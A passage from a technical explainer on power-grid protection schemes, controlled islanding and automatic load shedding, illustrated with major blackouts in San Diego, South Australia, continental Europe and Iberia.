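| Both of two detectors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three detectors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Voting among three detectors improves both figures but requires more equipment, and NERC accepts voting as a defence against false operation. The calculation is valid only if the detectors fail independently, and they will fail together if an engineer enters the same wrong setting in all three.

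The breakers can fail too. At 750 MW of imports, the city's scheme disconnects two blocks. If one of them stays connected, the remaining line carries 650 MW and opens two seconds later. Planners can guard against this by arming all three blocks, so that the flow still falls to 550 MW if one stays connected. But then an extra 100 MW of customers lose power whenever the scheme works properly, and a false operation cuts 300 MW instead of 200. NERC allows this over-arming as long as disconnecting the full amount does no other harm to the grid. Growing demand can change whether it does, which is one reason for the five-year check.

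In this example, dependability matters more for any single event, because a missed operation can black out a city with 1,200 MW of load. However, a missed operation does harm only when a line fails, whereas a false operation can occur at any time while the scheme is armed. The balance also changes if a false operation can itself cause a blackout.

### Arizona and Southern California, 8 September 2011

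Two schemes capable of serious harm operated within half a minute of each other in this blackout, which cut off power to about 2.7 million customers. The official FERC and NERC inquiry (2012) found that both had operated as they were set to.

The disturbance began at 15:27, when a 500 kV line carrying power from Arizona towards San Diego opened. The power shifted to the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility east of San Diego, and to five 230 kV lines that entered the San Diego area from the north at the San Onofre nuclear plant. Over the next ten minutes, overloaded equipment in and around the district disconnected, and the five lines carried more and more power. Southern California Edison, the utility to the north, had installed a scheme at San Onofre that would open all five lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps.

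At 15:37:55 the loss of another line pushed the current to 8,400 amps. The southern part of the district now depended on a single line, the S Line, for its connection to San Diego's network. This line had its own scheme to protect a transformer in the district from overload. When the flow into the district exceeded 269 MW, the scheme disconnected generators in Mexico that supplied the substation at the other end of the line. Above 289 MW, it opened the line.

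Three seconds later, the S Line scheme disconnected 432 MW of generation. San Diego had also been relying on those generators, so it drew more power from the north, and the current at San Onofre rose to about 9,500 amps. After another four seconds the scheme opened the S Line, which reduced the current to 8,700 amps, still too high. At 15:38:21 the San Onofre scheme disconnected all five lines, leaving San Diego in an island with so little generation that UFLS could not prevent a blackout.

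The transformer protected by the S Line scheme was carrying only 38% of its normal rating, and its own relay would not have acted below 178%. In the inquiry's simulations, whether San Diego lost power depended on what the scheme did. If it had opened only the line, the current at San Onofre would have settled at about 7,730 amps, below the San Onofre scheme's threshold of 8,000 amps. The Imperial Irrigation District would still have collapsed, but San Diego would probably have kept its power. If the S Line scheme had done nothing, or had disconnected only the generators, the current would have stayed above the threshold and the San Onofre scheme would have operated anyway.

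Nobody had properly studied how the two schemes would affect each other or the wider grid. At the time, WECC's definition of a remedial action scheme excluded "safety nets", as Southern California Edison classified the San Onofre scheme, and "local area" schemes, which included the S Line's. The S Line scheme may no longer have been necessary, because the district had added a transformer and engineers had reconfigured a substation near San Diego. The San Onofre scheme had never operated before, and its owner had not foreseen that both nuclear units would shut down while still connected to the healthy grid to the north. Operators were watching a lower limit on the five lines, thought they had 30 minutes to correct a breach of it, and had no alarm for the 8,000-amp threshold.

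FERC and NERC also simulated a false operation of the San Onofre scheme on an otherwise normal day and found that it could black out San Diego when the area's load exceeded 3,500 MW. The load was above that level for 851 hours in 2010, or about 10% of the year. In a simulation of the 2011 event without the scheme, the grid stayed stable outside the Imperial Irrigation District and the Yuma area of Arizona. San Diego would therefore have been better off without the scheme on the one occasion when it acted.

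PRC-012-2 now requires the reviews that these schemes lacked, but limited-impact schemes still get lighter treatment. NERC automatically gave limited-impact status to existing western "local area" schemes that had been through the regional review process. Every five years, planners must check that such a scheme could not cause a cascade by operating falsely or failing to operate. In 2011 the S Line scheme operated as it was set to, so it did neither. The separate check for harmful interactions is most likely to catch a similar problem.

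### South Australia, 28 September 2016

In South Australia, the problem was the lack of a scheme that could act quickly enough. Shortly before the blackout, the state was using 1,826 MW, of which wind farms supplied 883 MW, gas plants 330 MW and imports from neighbouring Victoria 613 MW. Tornadoes then damaged three transmission lines, and the resulting faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes.

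Wind turbines can ride through such voltage dips, but eight wind farms had a protective setting that allowed only two or five dips in two minutes, depending on the farm. When more occurred, turbines stopped or disconnected. A ninth farm recovered too slowly from each dip, and together the nine lost 456 MW in under seven seconds. AEMO, the grid operator, had not known about the setting because the wind farms' simulation models did not include it, according to its own report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017).

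Extra power flowed in from Victoria over the two alternating-current circuits of the Heywood Interconnector until the flow reached about 890 MW. By then, South Australia's generators were falling out of step with the rest of the eastern Australian grid. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farms reduced their output, a relay opened both circuits. AEMO judged that the relay had operated correctly, because staying connected could have spread the disturbance. Frequency in the state then fell by an average of around 6 Hz per second, dropping below 47 Hz about half a second after the circuits opened. UFLS had not disconnected any substantial load by then, and some 850,000 customers lost power.

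UFLS had prevented a statewide blackout in three similar separations. The rates of frequency fall below are approximate because they come from the RoCoF formula, with the peak flow on the interconnector used as the power shortage.

| Date | Local generation lost | Peak flow on interconnector | Stored energy | Initial fall in frequency | Did UFLS cut enough load? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1999 | 520 MW | 950 MW | 10.7 GW·s | 2.2 Hz/s | Yes |
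| 8 March 2004 | 480 MW | 825 MW | 7.6 GW·s | 2.7 Hz/s | Yes |
| 14 March 2005 | 465 MW | 900 MW | 11.1 GW·s | 2.0 Hz/s | Yes |
| 28 September 2016 | 456 MW | 890 MW | 3.0 GW·s | 7.4 Hz/s | No |

The losses were similar in all four cases. The main difference in 2016 was that fewer synchronous generators were running, so the state had much less inertia.

Wind farms soon raised the number of voltage dips their turbines would tolerate. Imports were also limited so that losing the interconnector alone would not make frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second. With 3 GW·s of stored energy, that limit allows imports of only 360 MW. Even this would not guarantee that UFLS could cope with another event like that of 2016. If the state lost 456 MW of its own generation and then the interconnector, it would be more than 800 MW short, and frequency would fall at nearly 7 Hz per second. A lower initial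 flow does make separation less likely. AEMO also recommended studying a scheme that would detect a sudden excessive flow on the interconnector and cut load fast enough to prevent separation. In 2016, such a scheme would have had well under a second to act.

### South Australia's later schemes

ElectraNet, South Australia's transmission company, built a System Integrity Protection Scheme with three stages. Batteries inject power first, then the scheme disconnects customers, and if the state is still losing synchronism, the last stage separates it from Victoria. ElectraNet's *Report on the Special Protection Scheme* (2019) covers the company's experience with the scheme and the move towards wide-area protection, which compares measurements from distant parts of the grid.

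The state is now gaining a second alternating-current link, to New South Wales. Construction was complete by June 2026, but some testing and energisation remained, according to ECD Online's *Australia's EnergyConnect project is almost ready to go live* (2026). Having two links makes the state harder to isolate, but it creates the same problem as the city's two lines. If one link fails while carrying a lot of power, the extra flow can push the other out of step. Integrating the new link therefore included designing, deploying and commissioning remedial action schemes in three states, according to *Managing South Australia's power system under non-credible contingencies with two AC interconnectors* (2026).

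*Enhancing South Australia's Grid Resilience Through Synchrophasor Measurements*, by Norris, Khan and colleagues, describes a design with one part that recognises events and another that responds to their effects. The first part detects that an interconnector has opened and disconnects load or generators according to the flow about five seconds earlier. The second part covers events that the first misses, such as the loss of several power stations in succession. It changes the output of batteries at one set of thresholds and disconnects load or generators at another.

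Among other measurements, the second part uses the phase angle between South Australia and its neighbours, which is how far the voltage wave in one place lags behind the wave in the other. The angle grows as more power flows between them, and engineers generally treat 90 degrees as the point where synchronism is lost. A frequency difference of 0.2 Hz widens the angle by 72 degrees per second. If the angle is already 60 degrees, it will reach 90 in about 0.4 seconds, so the scheme can act on the projected angle instead of waiting for the measured angle to get there.

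The scheme also calculates how much power the state is short of. The flow on the interconnectors is a poor guide at first, because it takes about a second to reach its peak after a power station fails. The controller therefore adds the power that the spinning rotors are giving up:

Total shortage = imports + 2 · E · RoCoF / f₀

Suppose the state is importing 300 MW, has 6 GW·s stored in its rotors and loses a 400 MW power station. At first, imports are still 300 MW and frequency falls at 1.67 Hz per second, which means the rotors are supplying 400 MW. A moment later, imports may have risen to 500 MW while the fall has slowed to 0.83 Hz per second, which means the rotors are supplying 200 MW. Imports and rotor power add up to 700 MW both times. As with adaptive load shedding, a wrong figure for stored energy gives a wrong answer.

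For dependability, ElectraNet's design runs the controller at two sites, and either can act alone. The scheme can therefore still operate if one site fails, but a false command from either can disconnect customers. A separate control unit tracks which batteries, loads and generators are available. Such equipment can be out of action for long periods. The Waratah Super Battery, which supports a protection scheme in New South Wales, has had to run at 350 MW because of transformer faults, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Waratah Super Battery transformer replacement scheduled for Q3 2026 delivery in Australia*.

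Engineers choose the thresholds by replaying many simulated disturbances through the controller. They mark the cases where it must act and where it must not, then look for settings that separate the two. As Norris and colleagues point out, a dangerous disturbance may at first look like a harmless one. A higher threshold makes the distinction more certain but leaves less time to act.

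## Splitting a failing grid into islands

Few lines cross South Australia's border, so when the state's grid falls out of step with its neighbours, its protection scheme has an obvious place to cut. Most large grids have many more paths between regions. If relays react one line at a time, they can break such a grid into islands with far too much or far too little generation. Controlled islanding is meant to give each island a reasonable chance of surviving on its own.

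### How groups of generators fall out of step

The voltage wave in an exporting region runs ahead of the wave in the importing one. For a line without losses, the flow between them is

P = Pmax · sin δ

where δ is the phase angle and Pmax is the most the line can carry. Up to 90 degrees, a wider angle carries more power, and this holds the regions together. If rotors in the exporting region speed up slightly, the angle widens, the region exports more, and the extra export slows the rotors again. Past 90 degrees, a wider angle carries less power. The exporting region then has a surplus that speeds up its rotors, the importing region slows down, and the angle keeps growing.

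Suppose two identical lines, each with a Pmax of 1,000 MW, together carry 1,200 MW. The angle is about 37 degrees, well within the stable range. If one line opens, the other can't carry 1,200 MW at any angle. The exporting region then has at least 200 MW that it can't deliver, and the regions lose synchronism unless generation or load changes very quickly.

As the angle between the regions approaches 180 degrees, the voltage near their electrical midpoint drops almost to zero and the current rises sharply. A distance relay detects short circuits by comparing voltage with current, and these readings resemble those of a short circuit, so the relay opens the line. Where the grid splits therefore depends on where the midpoint happens to be and how the relays are set. The split also tends to run through heavily loaded lines, and losing the power they carried leaves a deficit on one side and a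 surplus on the other, which an island may not survive. According to the Italian energy regulator AEEG's *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004), Italy separated from the rest of the continental grid on that date and then suffered an almost complete blackout.

After a disturbance, generators in the same region often speed up and slow down together, so the angles between their rotors hardly change even as the region drifts out of step with the rest of the grid. Engineers call such a set of generators a coherent group. A good cut runs between coherent groups. If it runs through one, it separates generators that would have stayed in step, and if it leaves two groups in the same island, they may keep drifting out of step with each other.

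### Whether and when to cut

Splitting a grid that would have recovered causes unnecessary shortages, but waiting too long means that automatic relay trips determine where it separates. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, describe the timing problem as finding the "point of no return", after which only islanding can prevent collapse. The decisions whether and when to split are therefore closely linked, since a controller has to predict, while there is still time to act, that the generators will not settle.

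Researchers have tried several ways of making that prediction. One uses a decision tree to recognise conditions that call for a split. Another calculates a risk index for each possible boundary from synchronised measurements across the grid, and a third calculates the time window in which a split would still leave the generators in step. Han and colleagues point out that all three rely on coherent groups estimated beforehand, and an actual disturbance may produce different ones. A method from 2019 determines in real time where and when to split. A simpler one from 2020 needs no wide-area communication because it relies on out-of-step relays at the generators.

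### Where to cut

Planners can state the third decision as an optimisation problem. They assign every bus, a node where lines, generators and customers connect, to one island, and open every line whose ends are in different islands. One common aim is to shed as little load as possible:

Load shed = sum over all islands of max(0, load − available generation)

Another is to interrupt as little power flow as possible:

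Disruption = sum over all cut lines of (|Pᵢⱼ| + |Pⱼᵢ|) / 2

Here Pᵢⱼ and Pⱼᵢ are the flows measured at the two ends of a line before the split. They differ slightly because of losses, so the formula takes their average.

Each coherent group must stay in one island, and working lines must connect all the buses within an island. In *PACE-QAOA* (2026), the number of coherent groups also sets the number of islands. *REGRID-QAOA* (2026) adds a minimum number of generator and load buses for each island, which rules out islands with only generators. Fuller models also limit the flow on each line and how far each generator can change its output.

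If the grid was balanced before the split and losses are ignored, an island's surplus or deficit can't exceed the total flow on the lines cut to isolate it. A cut that interrupts little power therefore leaves only small imbalances. But minimising the interrupted power and minimising the imbalances can still favour different cuts, as a small example shows.

Suppose a grid has four areas. A generates 600 MW and uses 300 MW, B generates 200 and uses 400, C generates none and uses 250, and D generates 500 and uses 350. Total generation and load are both 1,300 MW. The generators in A and B form one coherent group and must stay together, while D's generators are losing synchronism with them. C lies between the two sides, carries all the power that flows between them, and can join either one. Before the split, A and B together send 100 MW to C, and D sends 150 MW. The table assumes that generators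 can't raise their output in time and that each island spreads its cuts evenly over its load.

| | C joins A and B | C joins D |
|---|---|---|
| Flow interrupted | 150 MW | 100 MW |
| Island with a deficit | A, B and C: 800 MW generation, 950 MW load | C and D: 500 MW generation, 600 MW load |
| Total load shed | 150 MW | 100 MW |
| Shed in A | 47 MW | 0 |
| Shed in B | 63 MW | 0 |
| Shed in C | 39 MW | 42 MW |
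| Shed in D | 0 | 58 MW |
| Surplus in the other island | 150 MW | 100 MW |

Joining C to D sheds 50 MW less and ranks better under both formulas. Customers in A and B lose nothing, but customers in D lose 58 MW, when they would have lost nothing under the other cut. Customers in C are slightly worse off, because their island sheds 17% of its load instead of 16%. A solver that minimises total load shed does not account for this shift unless planners weight some customers more heavily than others.

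Reserves can change which cut is better. If A has 100 MW of generation that can respond at once and D has none, joining C to A and B leaves only 50 MW to shed. That cut now sheds less load than the alternative, although it still interrupts more power flow.

### Finding the cut on a large network

The four-area grid has only two possible cuts because only C is free to move. The 39-bus grid that engineers often use for testing has 10 generator buses and 29 others. If each of those 29 could join any of three islands, there would be about 69 trillion combinations, and every additional bus would triple the number. *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks* (Davarikia and Znidi, 2020) gives this combinatorial explosion as the reason real-time islanding is difficult.

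Exact solvers can discard whole families of cuts that can't beat the best one found so far, so they don't have to check every combination. A fast exact method exists for separating two generators while interrupting the least power flow. No known method is fast on every network when there are three or more groups of generators, or when each island must be roughly in balance. A controller may have only seconds, so researchers trade some accuracy or detail for speed.

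Slow coherency is the usual method for grouping the generators. It starts from a simplified model of small rotor movements,

Δδ″ = A · Δδ

where Δδ lists how far each rotor's angle is from its normal position, Δδ″ is the acceleration of those angles, and the matrix A combines the generators' inertia with the strength of the electrical links between them. The eigenvectors of A describe the patterns in which the rotors can swing, and the slowest patterns are usually those in which whole regions swing against each other. Suppose four identical generators stand in a row, and the links within the first pair and within the second pair are ten times as strong as the link between the pairs. In the slowest swing, the generators move in the proportions 1.0, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.0. The first two move together against the other two, so each pair is a coherent group.

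The calculation is quick, but it needs a detailed model of the grid, and the result can become outdated as power stations start and stop. It also doesn't identify which lines to open, so planners need a second method for that.

Spectral clustering applies similar mathematics to the network itself. It weights each line by the power it carries, calculates eigenvectors of a matrix built from those weights, and groups buses with similar values in the eigenvectors. The method is fast because it works with continuous numbers and converts them to a yes-or-no choice for each bus only at the end. Davarikia and Znidi adjust the weights to keep coherent generators together but impose no other constraint, so a cut that interrupts little power may still overload a line inside one of the islands.

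Mixed-integer optimisation can account for such limits directly. It gives each line a variable that is 1 if the line stays closed and 0 if it opens, and combines these variables with equations for power flow, generator output and load. If the solver finishes, it can prove that no better cut exists within the model. The basic model ignores voltage and reactive power, though later versions include reactive power or frequency limits. The main disadvantage is computing time, which can grow steeply with network size.

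Spectral clustering and mixed-integer optimization work well together. In *Improved Spectral Clustering for Multi-Objective Controlled Islanding of Power Grid*, Goubko and Ginz (2017) use spectral clustering to merge buses into larger blocks, then a mixed-integer solver to assign the blocks to islands. The size of the solver's problem depends on the number of islands, not the size of the grid. They tested the method on networks of up to 9,241 nodes.

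Han and colleagues combine slow coherency with a mixed-integer model on the 39-bus grid. In their simulation, a short circuit lasts 0.4 seconds and the generators lose synchronism. The method sorts the ten generators into three groups and selects five lines to open. When those lines open half a second after the fault clears, the generators within each group regain synchronism. The simulation covers only one fault, which lasts five times as long as the 80 milliseconds that relays took to clear the lightning fault in Britain in 2019.

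For grids with a lot of wind and solar power, the same review favours mixed-integer methods that identify the coherent groups from live measurements, because both the groups and the available generation change through the day. *PACE-QAOA*, *REGRID-QAOA* and *Q-MAP* (2026) apply quantum computing in search of faster solvers, but they still take the coherent groups as given.

*Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization* (Cheng and Clark, 2026) builds mathematical conditions for stability into the choice of cut, whereas many methods choose a cut first and only then simulate whether the islands are stable. It also chooses at the same time which lines to close again later. The algorithm improves a cut step by step, with a proven limit on how far its inner search can fall short of the best answer. Cheng and Clark tested it on simplified linear systems,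 so its performance on a real grid is still unknown.

### Three splits of the European grid

The continental European grid broke apart on 4 November 2006, 8 January 2021 and 24 July 2021, and no islanding algorithm determined the boundaries in any of these cases. Official investigations describe each separation in detail.

| | 4 November 2006 | 8 January 2021 | 24 July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | West; North-East; South-East | North-West; South-East | Iberia with a small part of France; the rest |
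| Surplus or deficit | West −8,940 MW; North-East over +10,000 MW; South-East about −770 MW | North-West −5,800 MW; South-East +5,800 MW | Iberia about −2,500 MW; the rest about +2,500 MW |
| Furthest frequency | About 49.0 Hz; 51.4 Hz; 49.8 Hz | 49.74 Hz; 50.6 Hz | 48.68 Hz; 50.06 Hz |
| Load shed | About 17,000 MW | About 1,700 MW, under contract | About 4,300 MW |
| Time to reconnect | 38 minutes | 63 minutes | 33 minutes |
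| Was the boundary planned? | No | No | Yes, in the final stage |

The 2006 split began when the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double-circuit line over the river Ems so that a cruise liner could pass beneath it. Its staff assumed without a calculation that the grid still met the N-1 criterion, according to *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental grid operators. Another line became heavily loaded. E.ON's relay at one end was set to open that line at 3,000 amps, but a neighbouring company's relay at the other end was set to 2,100 amps, and E.ON's dispatchers did not take the lower limit into account. At 22:10 they connected two busbars, the conductors that join lines within a substation. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amps, but it rose by 67 amps. The line opened, and within about 15 seconds a cascade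 had split the grid in three.

The western island shed load equal to almost twice its original deficit. As its frequency fell, another 10,900 MW of generation disconnected, including many small plants that only had to stay connected down to 49.5 Hz. More than 15 million households lost power. The south-eastern island was close to balance and shed no load.

The north-eastern island had too much power. About 6,200 MW of wind generation disconnected, which helped bring the frequency down from 51.4 to about 50.3 Hz. Wind farms then began to reconnect automatically, which pushed the frequency up again. Power stations in Poland and the Czech Republic had to cut their output to compensate, so more power flowed east from Germany, and a Czech line reached 140% of its limit. UCTE saw a real danger of a further split. An islanding method that counts only load shed would not account for this danger,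 because the island shed no load.

On 8 January 2021, a busbar coupler, a switch between two busbars, opened on overload in the Croatian substation of Ernestinovo. Much power was flowing from south-east to north-west at the time, and the voltage angle between Switzerland and eastern Europe was already close to 90 degrees. Two transformers opened next, and a Serbian line opened 23 seconds after the coupler. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) calls the loss of that line the point of no return. Distance relays then opened lines from the Adriatic to the Romanian–Ukrainian border. The investigators credited the relays with preventing worse instability and serious damage, but nobody had planned the boundary, which crossed the networks of at least four operators.

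This split did far less harm than the one in 2006. Frequency in the north-western island never came near 49.0 Hz, where automatic disconnection of firm load starts. Industrial customers with interruption contracts reduced load by about 1,300 MW in France and 400 MW in Italy, according to ENTSO-E's summary of the investigation. Another 296 MW of load disconnected outside these contracts. The island's size also helped. The same 5,800 MW imbalance moved frequency at 0.06 Hz per second in the north-west and 0.3 Hz per second in the south-east. By the RoCoF formula, the north-western island therefore had about five times as much stored energy as the south-eastern one.

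In July 2021 a wildfire in southern France caused faults on two parallel 400 kV circuits that carried power towards Spain. The French grid operator, RTE, did not know about the fire. After the first circuit failed, RTE and its Spanish counterpart ordered exports to Spain cut from 2,500 to 1,200 MW, but the second circuit failed before the cut took effect. A third line opened on overload 74 seconds later, and Spain and France lost synchronism. Within four seconds the remaining alternating-current links also opened.

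Part of this separation was planned. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021), both countries had installed relays as part of their defence plans to open the cross-border lines when they detected a loss of synchronism. Engineers had therefore chosen in advance where the grid would split, and the relays determined whether and when it did.

When Iberia separated from the Continental European grid, the first two stages of automatic load shedding still cut 3,561 MW in Spain and 680 MW in Portugal, and the first stage cut 65 MW in France. Roughly 2,400 MW of hydroelectric pumps had already disconnected or did so as the frequency fell. Including unintended disconnections, ENTSO-E puts the total load lost in Spain and Portugal at 4,872 MW. These cuts exceeded the lost imports partly because 3,764 MW of generation disconnected as well. In its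 *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, called it essential to keep generators on local networks connected. Separating along a planned boundary does not guarantee that the island will survive. In April 2025 the alternating-current lines to France opened again, and Iberia blacked out (ENTSO-E, 2026).

An islanding scheme would have had about 15 seconds to act in 2006 and 23 seconds in January 2021, measured from the first automatic disconnection to the split or the point of no return. In July 2021 it would have had more than a minute after the second circuit failed. That may be enough time for a computer to choose a cut, but hardly enough for control rooms in several countries to agree on one. An earlier cut would also have interrupted much of the same cross-border flow, so it might have made the islands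 easier to run without preventing large deficits.

### Joining the islands again

Operators can connect two islands only when the islands' frequencies, voltages and phase angles nearly match. In 2006, E.ON's equipment allowed a frequency difference of up to 0.5 Hz and an angle difference of up to 10 degrees. At a frequency difference of 0.3 Hz, the angle between two islands changes by 108 degrees per second, so it stays within 10 degrees of zero for less than 0.2 seconds at a time.

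After the breaker closes in that interval, the line has to pull two large groups of generators to the same speed, and the resulting power swings can make its relays open it again. Five attempts in Germany failed this way between 22:34 and 22:41. E.ON then tried to close several circuits in quick succession, so that a second would be in service before the first opened. Two more attempts failed after about three or four seconds before the western and north-eastern islands joined at 22:47. The south-eastern island joined them two minutes later.

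Cheng and Clark's method would wait until each island had settled before reconnecting any lines. In July 2021 Spanish operators first reconnected customers in steps of no more than 200 MW while bringing frequency back towards 50 Hz. The frequency difference was still 0.218 Hz when they closed the first line to France. Power swung over a range of 1,840 MW for about 30 seconds, but the line stayed closed.

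## When automatic load shedding fails or makes matters worse

Automatic load shedding rests on four assumptions:

- The grid's problem is a shortage of power.
- Opening a feeder's breaker removes demand.
- The relays control enough load to cover the shortage.
- Relays and breakers act before generators start to disconnect.

These assumptions were safer when large power stations supplied nearly all electricity and power flowed one way, from the transmission grid to customers. Over the past five years, schemes around the world have tended to cut less load in major events than planners expected, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US electricity research institute. EPRI's explanations include changed patterns of demand and small generators that disconnect when frequency changes quickly.

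### When frequency falls too fast

In South Australia in 2016, frequency fell too fast for load shedding to work, at about 6 Hz per second. At that rate it drops from 49.0 to 47.5 Hz in a quarter of a second, which leaves little margin for the 0.2 seconds that the relays and breakers in the earlier 10 GW example need to act. Generators may also disconnect before the frequency gets low because, according to AEMO, coal and gas units are not designed to ride through rates of change much above 1 Hz per second.

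Faster relays can save only a fraction of a second, so South Australia also limits the size of the emergency in advance. AEMO's *System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect* (2026) describes limits on the Heywood Interconnector that keep the rate of frequency change below 2 Hz per second if the interconnector fails. At that rate, the same 1.5 Hz drop takes 0.75 seconds. The limits also keep the flow low enough for the available load shedding to cover its loss. AEMO expects to lift them in most circumstances once the state's second interconnector is complete.

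### The Iberian blackout, second by second

In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, frequency fell only because excessive voltage was disconnecting generators. Under-frequency relays could detect the falling frequency but not the excessive voltage that caused it.

Power and voltage across Iberia swung twice in the half-hour before the blackout. Control rooms damped the swings by reducing exports and connecting more lines, which left the lines lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, when the swings pulled voltage down. They had to reconnect these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, according to ENTSO-E.

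Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less and voltage rose. Several conventional power stations that were supposed to control voltage also absorbed less than they should have. Voltage had little room to rise above its permitted range before generators were allowed to disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service.

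The table draws on Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), ENTSO-E's figures, and a summary in *Modern Power Systems* (2025) of the investigators' first report.

| Time | Frequency | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Near 50 Hz | A transformer near Granada opens on high voltage, which disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Near 50 Hz | Solar plants in Badajoz province disconnect (727 MW) |
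| 12:33:17–18 | Starts to fall | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Falling | Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe; imports over the alternating-current lines from France reach 4,609 MW |
| From 12:33:19 | 49.5 Hz | Relays cut about 2,000 MW of hydroelectric pumps; a gas plant in eastern Spain disconnects |
| | 49.3 Hz | Relays cut another 588 MW of pumps |
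| | 49.0 Hz | Relays start to cut industrial customers on the transmission grid (about 1,402 MW) and distribution feeders |
| 12:33:20.5 | – | The link to Morocco opens on low frequency, ending imports of 314 MW |
| 12:33:21.5 | 48.46 Hz | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:22.6 | 47.79 Hz | A nuclear unit disconnects |
| 12:33:23.4–23.6 | – | Two gas plants and three more nuclear units disconnect |
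| 12:33:24.0 | – | The direct-current link to France opens and the grid collapses |
| 12:33:27.3 | – | Voltage on the Spanish 400 kV grid is below 1 kV |

The order of some events is uncertain. McArdle (2026), in *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, quotes the investigators' warning that some recordings lacked accurate enough time stamps and that their list may omit some disconnections.

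The pumps and the industrial customers on the transmission grid together accounted for about 3,990 MW. The grid had lost just over 2,500 MW of generation by 12:33:18, including smaller losses in the preceding minute. The cut would have more than covered a simple shortage of that size. But generators kept disconnecting, and when the French lines opened, Iberia could no longer draw on the rest of Europe.

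Faulty relays do not seem to explain the failure. Red Eléctrica found that load shedding on the transmission grid operated at the right frequencies and within the required times, and the investigators judged that the schemes in both countries met the applicable requirements. The evidence is weaker for distribution feeders, because their owners did not give Red Eléctrica full figures for how much load they cut at each step, or when.

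The direct-current link from the Iberian grid to France stayed connected almost to the end of the collapse. It was set to export a constant 1,000 MW and kept doing so while relays were cutting off Spanish customers. Stopping the export would have reduced the shortage by as much as cutting off 1,000 MW of customers. The link had no function for responding to frequency, which Red Eléctrica attributes to a design decision by the French operator, RTE. Red Eléctrica now recommends such a function for existing and future direct-current links.

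### Why cutting customers raised the voltage

Load shedding leaves more reactive power on the grid, because the disconnected customers stop absorbing it and the lines that supplied them become lightly loaded. A line's approximate net production, meaning what it produces minus what it consumes, is

Q = B · V² − X · (P / V)²

where V is the voltage, P the power flow, and B and X are constants that depend on the line's length and construction. With V in kilovolts and P in megawatts, Q comes out in megavars (Mvar), the unit of reactive power.

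Suppose a 400 kV line produces 120 Mvar and has a series reactance of 60 ohms. At a flow of 600 MW it consumes 135 Mvar, so it absorbs a net 15 Mvar. If load shedding halves the flow to 300 MW, the line consumes only about 34 Mvar and produces a net 86 Mvar. Other equipment then has to absorb about 100 Mvar more.

If nothing does, voltage rises by roughly

ΔV / V ≈ ΔQ / S

where S is the short-circuit power at that point, a measure of how firmly the grid holds its voltage. With an S of 5,000 megavolt-amperes, an extra 100 Mvar raises voltage by 2%, or 8 kV. The gap between Spain's upper operating limit and the voltage at which generators were free to disconnect was 5 kV at most. These line values are invented, but the effect is of a realistic size. The transformer near Granada had been absorbing 165 Mvar, and after it opened, voltage at the nearby 400 kV substation rose from just under 418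 to 424 kV.

Losing a generator that absorbs reactive power lowers frequency and raises voltage. Cutting load corrects the frequency but raises voltage further, which can disconnect another generator. In Red Eléctrica's account, the earlier loss of wind and solar plants had mainly affected voltage in the south of Spain, and load shedding spread the problem to the northern half.

High voltage also offsets part of the load reduction, because many appliances draw more power at a higher voltage. Spain's load was 25,638 MW, according to Digital Substation (2026). If demand rose by 1% for each 1% rise in voltage, a 5% voltage rise would add nearly 1,300 MW, almost as much as the relays cut from industrial customers on the transmission grid.

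Blocking load shedding whenever voltage is high would have avoided the extra rise in voltage, but it would have let frequency fall faster.

### Did load shedding cause the collapse?

There is good evidence that load shedding raised the voltage. The effect follows from the physics, and ENTSO-E's diagram of causes includes the loss of reactive power absorption by load as well as by generators. Red Eléctrica and EPRI also agree on the effect, although they have reasons to disagree about the blackout. Red Eléctrica blames power stations for not controlling voltage, while Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, sponsored EPRI's review. EPRI concludes that load shedding in general tends to worsen overvoltage and speed up a collapse on grids with poor voltage control, but it does not estimate the size of the effect in Iberia.

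The claim that load shedding caused the collapse is much weaker, because the cascade was already under way. More than 2,500 MW of generation had disconnected before frequency reached 49.5 Hz and the first pumps disconnected. NESO, the British system operator, also reports that high voltage disconnected generators, then frequency dropped, and then demand disconnected. The investigators' simulations also suggest an earlier cause. As UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) stresses, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, whereas extra inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the European grid.

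It is harder to say whether load shedding sped up the collapse. It reduced Iberia's power shortfall by roughly 4,000 MW, which slowed the fall in frequency, but it also raised voltage further, which may have disconnected generators that would otherwise have stayed on. Separating the two effects would require reliable data from the distribution feeders and a simulation of the same few seconds without load shedding. Either way, load shedding probably changed the timing by only seconds, because generators were disconnecting far faster than anyone could have restored control of the voltage.

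### Defence plans that respond to voltage

Power Magazine lists the investigators' non-binding recommendations for defence plans. Grid companies should design the plans to detect and respond to rapid voltage changes and swings before the standard measures fail. They should redesign load shedding so that it does not disconnect solar generation along with customers, and give operators a live view of power flows and small generators down to individual feeders. Transmission companies, distribution companies and power producers should also hold joint drills and be able to supply standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.

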